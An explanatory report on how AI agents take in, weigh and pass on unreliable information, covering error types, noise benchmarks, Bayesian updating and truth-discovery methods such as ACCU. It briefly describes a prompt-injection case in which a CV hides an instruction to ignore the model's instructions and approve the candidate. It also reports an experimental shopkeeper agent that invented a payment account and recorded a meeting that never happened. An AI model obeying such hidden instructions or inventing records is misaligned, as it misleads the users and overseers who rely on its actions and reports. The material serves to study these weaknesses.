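# How autonomous AI systems cope with unreliable information, and how they add to it

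## What an AI agent takes in, and the ways information can be bad

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses its own steps toward a goal, uses tools such as search engines or payment services, and acts with little supervision. Most agents today run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. A person may catch a chatbot's factual error before acting on it, but an agent may already have acted on its own error, for example by placing an order. Agents take most of their facts from web pages, databases, people and other programs, and much of this material is mistaken, outdated, contradictory or written to mislead. Agents also write, and other agents read some of what they write.

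### One pass of the cycle

Most agents work in a loop that *ReAct* (2022) introduced for language models. *SemaClaw* (2026), a technical description of a personal-assistant agent, gives the steps as thought, action, observation, then thought again. In the thought step, the model writes where the task stands and what to do next. In the action step, it calls a tool. In the observation step, the tool's output, called the tool return, is added to the context, which is the text the model reads before its next thought.

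Xu's (2026) survey of the field, *AI Agent Systems*, divides the loop into more steps. The agent takes an observation, retrieves relevant information from its stored memory, proposes an action, checks the proposal, carries it out and updates its memory. Xu also sorts actions by whether they are reversible. Unlike a database lookup, which is harmless and takes few resources, a payment is hard to reverse, so it makes sense to gather more evidence, or ask a person, before making one.

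*SemaClaw* says the loop can correct itself, because an observation that contradicts the agent's expectation can redirect its next thought. This helps when the observation is right, but a false tool return can just as easily lead the agent to abandon a correct expectation. Since the return stays in the context, it can also affect later steps.

Information reaches an AI agent through six channels: model memory (what the model learned in training and can state without looking anything up), search results, the output of other tools, the user, other agents, and the agent's own notes. An experiment in the spring of 2025 shows most of these channels in use and how they can go wrong. The AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent could search the web, email wholesalers (Andon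 Labs played the wholesaler without telling it), chat with customers and keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history would not fit in its context. Customers talked it into discounts. For a while, the agent told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. Its notes came to describe a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place, and nothing in the text of such a note would show an agent reading it later that the meeting was invented.

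The second phase, with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, added other agents. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a "CEO" agent meant to supervise the shopkeeper. It turned down over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic attributes this to the two agents running on the same underlying model and so sharing many blind spots. Unsupported claims from people also remained a problem. When a staff member said, with no evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a certain name, the shopkeeper accepted it. One of the changes that helped most was making the shopkeeper double-check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them.

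### A purchasing agent and a part that must not fail

Suppose an agent buys parts for an aircraft maintenance company and needs engine bearings. A bearing that fails in flight can destroy the engine. Two suppliers, Alder and Birch, offer the part. The agent has found Alder's certificate for the bearing, several hundred customer reviews of Alder, a two-year-old Alder price list, and a press release in which Birch says Alder's bearings did badly in a test.

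This small pile can hold most of the ways in which information goes bad:

- **Random noise.** One reviewer's parcel came late and another was in a good mood. The ratings scatter around what the bearings deserve, too high about as often as too low.
- **Systematic bias.** Alder gives a discount to anyone who leaves a review, and this pushes all the ratings up.
- **Outdated information.** The price list was correct when Alder printed it, and then prices rose.
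- **Contradiction.** Alder's certificate gives a load rating of 40 kilonewtons, and Birch's press release gives 31 for the same bearing under the same conditions. At least one figure is wrong, and the clash alone does not reveal which.
- **Honest error.** A clerk at Alder swapped two digits on the certificate.
- **Deliberate deception.** Alder forged the certificate.
- **Invented detail.** The agent's own summary contains a certificate number that appears in none of the documents. The model made it up, as it made up the payment account in Anthropic's shop.

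These kinds of bad information overlap, and some look identical to an agent that has only its context to go on. A mistyped certificate and a forged one may carry the same wrong number, but a further check will turn up different things. The clerk swapped the digits by accident, so the mistake could as easily have hurt Alder as helped it, and a phone call to Alder will probably clear it up. A forger chooses the number to influence the buyer, and when the certificate is forged, the phone call reaches the forger.

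Birch's press release could also mislead even if every sentence in it is true. *Large Language Models as Information Sources* (2025), a typology of the poor information that language models produce, lists misprioritization and exaggeration alongside factual error. People do both too. For example, Birch could open with a real test that was run at a temperature no engine reaches, and not mention the temperature until the last paragraph.

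The UK Serious Fraud Office's February 2026 press release, *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*, describes a real case of certificate forgery. The trader AOG Technics sold over 60,000 aircraft engine parts between January 2019 and July 2023 with forged release certificates, the documents used to certify that a part is airworthy. Its director doctored genuine certificates on a home computer, made false shipping memos and invented sales and quality managers to sign the paperwork. A buyer who compared the certificate, the memo and the manager's email could have found that all three agreed, because the same person had produced them. The scheme collapsed when an airline asked the manufacturer Safran whether a part was authentic.

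False information also differs in the intent behind it. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) distinguishes four kinds: rumor, which is false but not designed to deceive; satire, which is deliberately false but not meant to deceive; disinformation, which is deliberately false and meant to deceive; and "botbait", which is disinformation aimed at AI agents in particular. Crude botbait already exists in fake marketplace listings that warn human readers away but are meant to catch automated buyers. Botbait is one kind of planted content, the false or slanted material that people publish for AI systems to pick up. Developers have started to build such hazards into tests. In the simulation described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year and has to deal with adversarial suppliers and deliveries that arrive late or never.

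### What bad input does to agents

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted the faults they found in logs of people working with agents. Users gave vague or contradictory instructions, added irrelevant material, drifted off topic or probed the agent's limits. Tools failed outright, or returned incomplete, false, misleading or bloated output. The researchers then used a language model to add such faults to existing tests, keeping every task solvable, and ran 24 models from 2025 and earlier on the altered tests. Success fell by 20.8% on average.

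Faults in tool returns generally lowered agents' scores more than faults in the user's requests. On τ²-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated user while it operates tools, GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 on clean input, 0.72 with user faults and 0.61 with tool faults. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model can often use common sense to make sense of a muddled request, but can learn the state of the outside world only through its tools. This is plausible, but the gap did not appear in every test. On VitaBench, a second set of interactive tasks, GPT-5.2 dropped from 0.53 to 0.45 under either kind of fault.

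"Noise" in that study covers nearly everything in the list above, including deception. The researchers also tuned the faults to trip up a strong model, OpenAI's o3, so the results are closer to what a hostile supplier could cause than to the effects of ordinary faults. They report that models which reason at length tend to treat a fault as a meaningful signal and build an argument around it. But in their own tests of tool faults on τ²-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell less with reasoning on (from 0.73 to 0.57) than with it off (from 0.71 to 0.48).

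Evidence conflicts on whether it is worse for an agent to get no answer or a wrong one. In *AgentNoiseBench*, outright tool failures were the most destructive tool fault and brought the average score down to 0.31. But *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey of search for language models, cites evidence that misleading text in the context can hurt answers more than missing text. Both are probably right about their own setting. A model that finds no document can still answer a question from memory, whereas an agent that cannot reach the ordering system cannot order. A success score also treats all failures alike. A purchasing agent that stops because the certificate database is down fails the task, just like one that buys a bad bearing, but only the second failure could put that bearing into an engine. Most research so far has measured these weaknesses, and *Learning to Act under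 Noise* (2026) points out that little of it has tried to train agents to overcome them.

### False statements and hidden commands

Security researchers have paid more attention to a neighboring problem, prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in a document that an agent reads. The term dates from 2022, and David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden an instruction in it to ignore the model's other instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Database software can keep the two apart, so the older attack known as SQL injection has a proper fix, but David C thinks prompt injection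 may never have one.

A false statement can mislead an agent without containing a command. Schlichtkrull compares two messages from a website that sells airline tickets for £100. In the first, the site tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. In the second, it promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. A filter that looks for commands could catch the first message, but the second contains only a claim. An honest seller with a generous refund policy would write the same sentence, so an agent has to look beyond the message to tell whether the promise is true.

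Agents often pass on deceptive information. Schlichtkrull gave 19 models, all available by 2025, sixty invented scenarios in which a search had turned up a deceptive document, and asked whether to include it in a summary for the user. The models passed on between 61.7% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 98.3% of the documents. When the prompt also contained a fact-check and a warning about the source, most models passed on fewer than one in ten. However, all sixty documents were bad, so a low figure could reflect either good judgment or a reluctance to pass on anything that carries a warning. From here on, this report covers false statements rather than hidden commands.

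### Why more reviews do not cure a bias

Random noise and systematic bias call for different remedies, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let the bearings deserve some true score out of 100. Each review equals that score, plus 3 points of bias from Alder's discount, plus a random error of typical size 10 that is independent from one reviewer to the next. The agent averages n reviews. Independent errors partly cancel, so the variance of the random part (its typical size squared) shrinks from 100 to 100/n. The bias is the same in every review and survives the averaging whole. The squares of the two parts add up:

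typical error of the average = √(3² + 10²/n) = √(9 + 100/n)

"Typical error" here means the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. The last column shows what happens if the agent halves the bias.

| Reviews averaged | Typical error, bias 3 | Typical error, bias 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| 25 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

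When the agent has only one review, the bias hardly matters and the agent should read more reviews. After a hundred, reading more is nearly useless, because no number of reviews brings the error below 3. The agent then needs a different kind of evidence, such as a few bearings that the company has measured itself, to estimate the bias and subtract it. Outdated information behaves like bias here, since ten copies of the old price list are all wrong by the same amount.

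Bias is also harder to notice. The agent can see that the reviews scatter by about 10 points, so the textbook formula puts the uncertainty of an average of 100 reviews at 10/√100, or 1 point, but the actual error is about 3. With 10,000 reviews the formula gives 0.1 and the error is still about 3, so the extra data has mostly made the agent more confident in a wrong number.

### How far one source should move a belief

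Many of the agent's questions have a yes-or-no answer: does this bearing meet the standard? The rule for such cases goes back to Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763, after his death. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of this report if the claim is true ÷ chance of this report if it is false)

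An inspector who is right 80% of the time, whether or not a bearing meets the standard, passes a good bearing with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the bearing meets the standard by 0.8/0.2 = 4. An agent that started at even odds moves to 4 to 1, or 80%. An agent with good reason for suspicion, which started at 1 to 9 (10%), moves only to 4 to 9, about 31%, and should still not buy. An inspector who is right half the time multiplies the odds by 1, so the verdict gives the agent no information.

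The same rule shows how forgery weakens a certificate as evidence. If 90% of sound bearings come with a certificate and only 9% of unsound ones do, a certificate multiplies the odds that a bearing is sound by 10, taking an agent from even odds to 91%. If cheaper forgery raises the share of unsound bearings with certificates to 60%, the factor falls to 1.5, and a certificate takes the agent only to 60%.

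## How reliable a source is, and how to estimate it without knowing the answers

The inspector who checked bearings was right 80% of the time, and the agent could use that figure to work out how far a pass should move its belief. Real sources do not come with such a figure, so an agent, or the person who builds it, usually has to estimate it from the claims that are in doubt.

### What reliability is, and what resembles it

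A source's reliability, also called its accuracy, is the probability that a claim it makes is correct. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a Google paper on scoring websites, defines it as the probability that a site gives the correct value for a fact, assuming it gives one, so omitting facts doesn't lower a site's reliability. Suppose Alder's catalogue lists six bearings without a mistake, and Birch's lists six hundred with sixty mistakes. Alder is more reliable (100% against 90%), but Birch has far higher completeness, the share of questions that a source answers, so a buyer who needs a rare part may have to start with Birch.

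Popularity is easy to mistake for reliability. The Google researchers found that 14 of 15 gossip sites were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, a score based on the links that point to a page, but all 15 were in the bottom half by estimated accuracy. Language models seem to make a similar mistake. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) found in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* that 13 models relied on a source's popularity about twice as much as on its reliability, though they gave little weight to either.

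Honesty concerns intent, so an honest source can still be wrong, like the clerk who swapped two digits on Alder's certificate. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) point out in *A Survey on Truth Discovery* that "reliability" means the chance that a source states the truth in some models, and only the chance that it intends to in others. Calibration, a third property, is how closely a source's stated confidence matches how often it is right. An inspector who always reports being 60% sure and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but not very useful.

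A source can be right most of the time and still give an agent no useful information. Suppose 95% of bearings are sound and an inspector passes every one. The inspector is right 95% of the time, but a pass leaves the odds that a bearing is sound unchanged, because bad bearings pass as often as good ones. For yes-or-no questions, it is safer to keep two numbers, here the chance of passing a sound bearing and the chance of passing a bad one.

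### Doctors who disagree

An agent that has an answer key can estimate a source's reliability by counting how often the source is right. Without a key, the reasoning is circular, because the agent needs to know which claims are true to identify good sources, and it relies on good sources to decide which claims are true.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate how often each observer errs without knowing the true answers. They were working with medical records, in which several people may record different answers about the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) describe the model in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. Each patient belongs to one true category, which nobody observes, and each doctor has a table of error rates, which gives the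 probability of every possible rating for every true category. For example, a doctor who often rates moderate cases as severe, but never the reverse, has a different table from one who makes both errors.

The computation starts from a rough guess at each patient's true category, such as the majority rating. It estimates each doctor's error table as if that guess were right, then uses the tables to compute better probabilities for each patient's category. It then re-estimates the tables from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Statisticians call this the EM algorithm, for expectation and maximization. It can work because the pattern of disagreement is evidence of each doctor's accuracy. If two doctors nearly always agree and a third often differs from both, the third is probably the one making mistakes, unless the other two share an error.

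*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proved that, under the model's assumptions, a version of the method has an exponentially small error rate, with an exponent that depends on the quality of the crowd. The method can go badly wrong on small data sets. Pullin and colleagues note that the EM version often estimates error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. A doctor with an estimated error rate of zero can never be outvoted, which is unreasonable when the estimate is based on a handful of patients. To prevent this, they start each row of the error table with imaginary ratings, by default eight, of which 60% are correct.

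### The ACCU model

Websites pose the same problem with many more sources and many more possible answers. Computer scientists call the task truth discovery. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) introduced a model named ACCU, which needs only one accuracy figure per source. The original model also tests whether sources copy from each other. *Data Fusion* (2015), by the same researchers, uses the name for a simpler version without that test, which is the version explained here.

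Let A be a source's accuracy, and suppose that each question has one true answer and n possible false ones. The source states the true answer with probability A. If its errors spread evenly, it states any particular false answer with probability (1 − A)/n. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the weight of its vote:

weight = n × A ÷ (1 − A)

This is the same kind of factor as the one by which the inspector's pass multiplied the odds. If the sources are independent, their weights multiply, so the score of an answer is the product of the weights of all the sources that state it. An answer that nobody states has a score of 1. To get a probability:

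belief in an answer = its score ÷ the sum of the scores of all n + 1 possible answers

The accuracies are unknown at the start, so the model alternates:

1. Give every source the same accuracy, for example 0.8.
2. Compute the belief in every answer from the current accuracies.
3. Set each source's new accuracy to the average belief in the answers that it states.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the accuracies settle.

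Weighting sources by accuracy can overturn a majority. For example, two sources with accuracy 0.9 might give one answer to a question with ten possible false answers, while three sources with accuracy 0.6 give another. Each of the two more accurate sources has a weight of 10 × 0.9/0.1 = 90, and each of the other three has a weight of 10 × 0.6/0.4 = 15. Multiplying the weights gives the first answer a score of 90² = 8,100 and the second a score of 15³ = 3,375, so the first answer wins, with a belief of 71% against 29%.

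One more mediocre source on the other side would raise the figure from 3,375 to 50,625 and reverse the result. On a yes-or-no question, with only one possible false answer, it would take eleven such sources to beat the same pair. Fewer are needed when there are ten false answers because independent sources that are wrong rarely give the same one, so agreement among even mediocre sources is strong evidence. This reasoning fails if the sources copy from each other, because they can then repeat the same error.

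### Two rounds by hand

Li and colleagues illustrate truth discovery with three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians.

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
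| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

In the survey's illustration, Source 2 is right every time. A majority vote gives the wrong answer for Obama and has to pick at random for Gandhi, while truth discovery gets all six answers right.

Running ACCU on the table gives a worse result. With ten false answers per question and a starting accuracy of 0.8, every source starts with a weight of 40. For Obama, Kenya scores 40 × 40 = 1,600 and Hawaii scores 40. Nine other places score 1 each, so the belief in Kenya is 1,600/1,649, or 97%. In the other two-against-one splits, the majority answer also gets 97%, and each of the three answers for Gandhi gets 31%. Averaging the beliefs in each source's six answers gives new accuracies of 0.39 for Source 1 and 0.70 for the other two.

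In the second round Source 1 has a weight of 6.3, and the other two have 23.7. The belief in Kenya falls to 82%. Further rounds bring it down to about 70%, where it stays.

The model cannot find the right answer here because Sources 2 and 3 have identical patterns of agreement. They agree with each other three times, and each agrees with Source 1 once and twice gives an answer that no other source gives. Any method that treats the sources alike and uses only their patterns of agreement must give Sources 2 and 3 the same score, so choosing Hawaii requires outside knowledge.

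A single known fact is enough. Suppose the agent has checked that Gandhi was born in Porbandar, and fixes that belief at 100%.

| | Source 1 accuracy | Source 2 accuracy | Source 3 accuracy | Belief in Kenya | Belief in Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known fact, round 1 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 97% | 2% |
| No known fact, round 2 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 82% | 13% |
| Gandhi known, round 1 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 97% | 2% |
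| Gandhi known, round 2 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 64% | 30% |
| Gandhi known, round 3 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 44% | 49% |

Hawaii leads by the third round, and its lead grows after that, although two of the three sources still say Kenya. The fact about Gandhi is unrelated to Obama, but it raises Source 2's estimated accuracy and lowers that of the other two, so Source 2's vote for Hawaii outweighs their two votes for Kenya.

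Larger tables have fewer exact ties. *Data Fusion* reports a test on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who had written a book. The researchers checked 100 of the books against their covers. A plain vote gave the right author list for 71 of them, and ACCU, which weights sources by accuracy, did so for 79. Adding a test for copying raised the figure to 87, so accuracy weights accounted for half of the total gain over a plain vote.

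### Blaming the page or blaming the reader

Scoring a website's accuracy requires a program to extract facts from its pages, and the program may misread them. Google had 16 such programs, called extractors, which turned sentences into simple statements like "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". Extraction errors were far more common than errors on the pages themselves. A method that ignores extraction errors will score accurate sites too low.

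*Knowledge-Based Trust* gives an example with eight pages and five extractors. Four pages state that Obama is American, two state that he is Kenyan, and two do not mention his nationality. If every combination of page and extractor gets a vote, the vote ties 12 to 12, because the poor extractors report "Kenya" from pages that never mention it.

The paper's method first estimates whether a page really makes a statement, and then whether the statement is true. For each extractor, let R be the chance that it reports a statement that is on the page, and Q the chance that it reports one that is not. A report multiplies the odds that the statement is on the page by R/Q, and the absence of a report multiplies them by (1 − R)/(1 − Q). The best extractor in the example has R = 0.99 and Q = 0.01, so a report from it multiplies the odds by 99 and the absence of one divides them by 99. The worst has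 0.17 for both, so its reports don't change the odds. The second step uses ACCU's weights to estimate whether the statements are true. With an accuracy of 0.6 for every page, the four American pages outweigh the two Kenyan ones, with a belief of 99.5%. The method then updates the accuracy of the pages and the quality of the extractors, and repeats both steps. An agent built on a language model faces the same problem, because it can misread a price table and then conclude that the shop is unreliable.

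Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues applied this to 2.8 billion facts extracted from more than two billion pages. They could score the 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites from which the system had, by its own estimate, correctly extracted at least five facts. To check the scores, they examined ten facts by hand from each of 100 random sites rated above 0.9, and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Most of the others failed because their facts were trivial, such as a Hindi film site repeatedly stating that its films are in Hindi. Two failed for being off topic and two for extraction errors (one site had two of these problems). No site failed because its facts were false. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5, so a ranking by links would have missed most of them. The hand check shows that the method rarely gives a bad site a high score, but because it covered only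 high-scoring sites, it provides little evidence about how often good sites score low.

### Where the estimates go wrong

The most serious danger is that most sources may be wrong. Li and colleagues note that most methods give all sources equal weight at the start, so the first round is effectively a plain vote. In one task they cite, 62% of the true answers each came from only one or two of 18 systems. When most sources share an error, the model rates them as accurate and gives them more weight, which makes the error harder to correct.

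AI agents that answer the same questions can fall into this pattern. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) gave multiple-choice exam questions to 13 agents built on five small open models. Six agents ran on Llama 3.2 and answered 43% to 49% of the questions correctly, while four ran on Qwen 2.5 and answered 76% to 83% correctly. The six Llama agents tended to agree with each other, so the classical methods ranked them as the most reliable and were less accurate than a plain vote.

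The best remedy is to anchor the estimates on known facts, as with Gandhi's birthplace. Berti-Equille found that picking the agent that scored best on 20 questions with known answers beat every method of combining answers on three of the benchmarks. Twenty questions give only a rough measure of accuracy, but that was enough in this pool. An agent that is right 80% of the time will typically score within about 9 points of that on 20 questions, which distinguishes it from an agent that is right 45% of the time but not from one that is right 76% of the time. Google's researchers used far more known facts. They set the starting accuracies from Freebase, a public database of facts, and the average squared error of their beliefs fell from 0.105 to 0.054. The true gain was probably smaller, because Freebase also supplied many of the answers used for scoring.

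Many sources also make too few claims to be judged. Google's extractors got fewer than five facts each from 74% of pages. A page with two claims, both correct, has an observed accuracy of 100%, but it deserves less trust than a page with 200 claims, all correct. Adding Pullin and colleagues' eight imaginary ratings, 60% of them correct, would give the first page an estimated accuracy of 68% and the second 98%. Google's system instead merged small pages with others from the same site. This improved the results when the starting accuracies were arbitrary, but made them slightly worse when the starting accuracies came from Freebase.

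A source may be accurate on one subject and poor on another, so it also needs a separate accuracy estimate for each, which conflicts with merging. Alder, for example, may give exact load ratings but unreliable delivery dates. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (Kucuk, Paton and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods, including DART, which keeps a separate accuracy estimate for each subject. But every extra subject leaves fewer claims from which to make each estimate. In the same tests, GPT-4o-mini read the conflicting records and chose the answers directly. With a suitable prompt, it did better than DART and three older methods on books, films and flights. One reason may be that it can recognize "J.R.R. Tolkien" and "John Ronald Reuel Tolkien" as the same person. It may also have learned in training who wrote the books, though this is a less likely explanation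 for the flight times.

Finally, sources change, and a source that knows how it is scored has a reason to change deliberately. Suppose Alder makes 200 correct statements and then 20 false ones. Its lifetime accuracy is still 91%, but its accuracy over the latest 40 statements is 50%. Giving more weight to recent claims would catch this sooner but make the estimate noisier. It would not stop a supplier that publishes hundreds of true, trivial facts and lies only on the certificate for an expensive part. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues suggest giving trivial facts less weight. Scoring claims separately by what the supplier stands to gain from them would also help, but high-stakes lies are rare, so there may be few past cases to learn from.

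### Ratings made by people

People can also judge sources directly. Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of sources they have repeatedly discussed, with a verdict on each, from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", which means that editors should normally not cite the source. Some outlets have different verdicts for different subjects. NewsGuard, an American company, employs journalists who score news sites from 0 to 100 using nine criteria. Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website, separately rates outlets' political leaning and how factual their reporting is.

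These ratings do not depend on most websites being right, and a human reader can notice a misleading headline above a true story. But they measure more than reliability. NewsGuard's criteria include whether a site reveals its owner and labels its advertising, which are good signs but do not show how many of its claims are correct. A score of 80 therefore does not mean that 80% of a site's statements are true, and an agent that entered it as 0.8 in the ACCU formula would have no basis for that number. Ratings of whole outlets are also of little use to an agent that buys bearings, since nobody rates most suppliers.

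All three have faced complaints of political bias. American conservatives have accused NewsGuard of marking down right-leaning outlets, and NewsGuard replies that it applies the same criteria to everyone. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, has made a similar complaint about its list. Critics of Media Bias/Fact Check say its placement of outlets on a left-right scale is subjective. Lower average scores for one side could come from either biased raters or a real difference in accuracy. A fair test would have people of different politics check random claims from outlets on both sides, without knowing which outlet each claim came from.

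### Putting reliability into retrieval

An agent that searches before it answers could use reliability to decide which documents to read. Most retrieval systems rank documents only by how closely they match the question, so a forged certificate can rank as high as a real one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes an alternative in which a model answers the question using each source separately, and a weighted vote combines the answers. This keeps the sources apart, but each added source requires more computation.

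Setting the weights by hand takes less work. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's score for matching the question by a weight for its type: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. They tested this on 120 health documents, ten of them deliberately misleading. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of misleading ones fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose on two of the ten questions.

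The rise in relevance is less encouraging than it looks, because the researchers judged relevance by topic and not by type of source. Most of the gain must have come about because the on-topic documents in this small collection happened to be of highly rated types. The researchers also acknowledge that the weights are guesses. Suppose a blog post matches a question at 0.95 and a government page at 0.70. With the preset weights, the government page ranks higher, at 0.63 to 0.48. If blogs had a weight of 0.70 instead of 0.50, the blog post would rank higher, at 0.67 to 0.63, and no measurement shows which weight is better. The researchers also note that anyone can get past the penalty by giving a misleading document a respectable label.

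Weights can instead be based on sources' past performance. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that raises a source's score when its documents contribute to a correct answer and lowers it when the answer is wrong. The scores are stored on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single administrator can alter, but they can still be wrong if the feedback behind them is wrong.

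They tested the system with six simulated sources, from entirely clean to entirely corrupted. In one version, all six held the same documents, with different shares of the key words replaced by random ones. In the other, each source held different documents. The table gives the percentage of questions the system answered correctly with the scoring method that estimates each sentence's contribution without seeing the correct answer.

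| Model | Sources hold | No weights | Learned weights | All sources clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | the same documents | 30.6 | 42.7 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | different documents | 28.7 | 30.6 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | the same documents | 37.4 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | different documents | 34.4 | 37.4 | 49.0 |

Learned weights recovered most of the loss when every source held the same documents, but little when each source held different ones, because the most reliable source often lacked the document that answered the question. Real sources are usually closer to the second case. Ranking by reliability alone also ignores relevance, and with the smaller model and shared documents it brought accuracy down to about 34%.

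The system also depends on feedback about whether each answer was right. In the experiment, this feedback came from an answer key. A real user who asks a question because they do not know the answer often cannot tell whether the response is right. They may mark a confident mistake as correct, which would raise the score of the source that supplied it.

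## When agreement between sources counts as evidence

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true. The copies would match even if the reports were false. Wittgenstein was writing about memory. Someone who checks a remembered train time by picturing the timetable has no way to check that the picture is correct. Similarly, AOG Technics' forged documents matched because one person had made them all.

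### The argument from agreement

Someone who believes a claim because several sources agree on it is usually relying on two premises:

1. Each source is more likely to make the claim if it is true than if it is false.
2. The sources are independent, meaning that once the truth is fixed, one source's report tells nothing about what another will report.

When sources err independently, each report multiplies the odds by its own factor. An inspector who is right 80% of the time, on sound and faulty bearings alike, is four times as likely to pass a sound bearing as a faulty one, so the factor is 4. If three such inspectors independently pass the same bearing, an agent that started at even odds moves to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), or about 98%, that the bearing is sound. Three copies of one inspector's report take it only to 4 to 1, or 80%, because the copies would match the first report whether or not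 the bearing was sound.

When the first premise fails and sources are wrong more often than right, their agreement counts against a claim. If the three inspectors are each right only 40% of the time, each pass multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, and three passes lower the agent's probability from 50% to 23%. Sources can be this bad when the truth is surprising, or when someone profits from the false answer.

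Frequent agreement does not refute the second premise, which is about errors. Two independent inspectors who are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of bearings, mostly because both are right.

Dependence also comes in degrees. Suppose the second inspector copies the first one's verdict half the time and inspects the bearing the other half. If both pass it, the second pass multiplies the odds that the bearing is sound by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, compared with 4 for a fully independent inspector. If the second inspector copies 80% of the time, the factor is 1.14. This is still corroboration, the support a claim gains from another source that is at least partly independent, but it is weak.

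A word-for-word copy can corroborate a claim if the copier checked the claim first. Suppose a trade magazine reprints suppliers' test results, and its editor approves 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. A reprint then triples the odds that the result is true.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about majorities in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two answers, that each voter has the same probability of being right, and that their errors are independent. If that probability is above one half, the majority in a group of three or more is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 voters and 98% of the time with 101. If each voter is right only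 40% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time.

With more than two possible answers, voters can be much less accurate than this and still be right as a group. In the 2009 paper that introduced ACCU, Dong and colleagues proved that the most common answer is the most likely to be true as long as each independent source is more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one. With ten false answers, an accuracy just above 1/11, or about 9%, is enough. But the proof assumes that errors are spread evenly over the false answers, so the result can fail when one false answer is more attractive than the others.

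Condorcet's jury theorem does not hold when voters share evidence, even if each voter is better than chance. Suppose many buyers read the same test report, which is sound in 80% of cases and misleading in the rest. Each buyer judges a bearing correctly 70% of the time after a sound report and 30% of the time after a misleading one, or 62% of the time overall. As the crowd grows, the majority's accuracy levels off at 80%, because the majority is wrong whenever the report is misleading, and the buyers need a second report to do better. If their errors were independent, a large crowd would almost always be right.

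### Catching a copier by its mistakes

Websites seldom disclose copying, so an agent has to infer it. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) compares this to a teacher checking whether pupils copied from each other in a multiple-choice quiz. Shared wrong answers are much more suspicious than shared right answers, because two pupils who both answer correctly may both have studied.

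Dong and colleagues quantify this. Suppose an independent source is wrong 20% of the time, each question has ten possible false answers, and a copier copies 80% of what it publishes. Two independent sources both err on a question with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and they then pick the same false answer one time in ten, so the chance of a shared false answer is 0.004. If one source copies the other, that chance is about 0.16, because the copier usually repeats the original's mistakes.

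| On one question, two sources give | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies | Factor on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same true answer | 0.640 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| the same false answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
| different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

In the paper's example, five sources list where five computer scientists work. Source 1 is right about all five. Sources 4 and 5 copied from Source 3, and Source 5 changed one answer.

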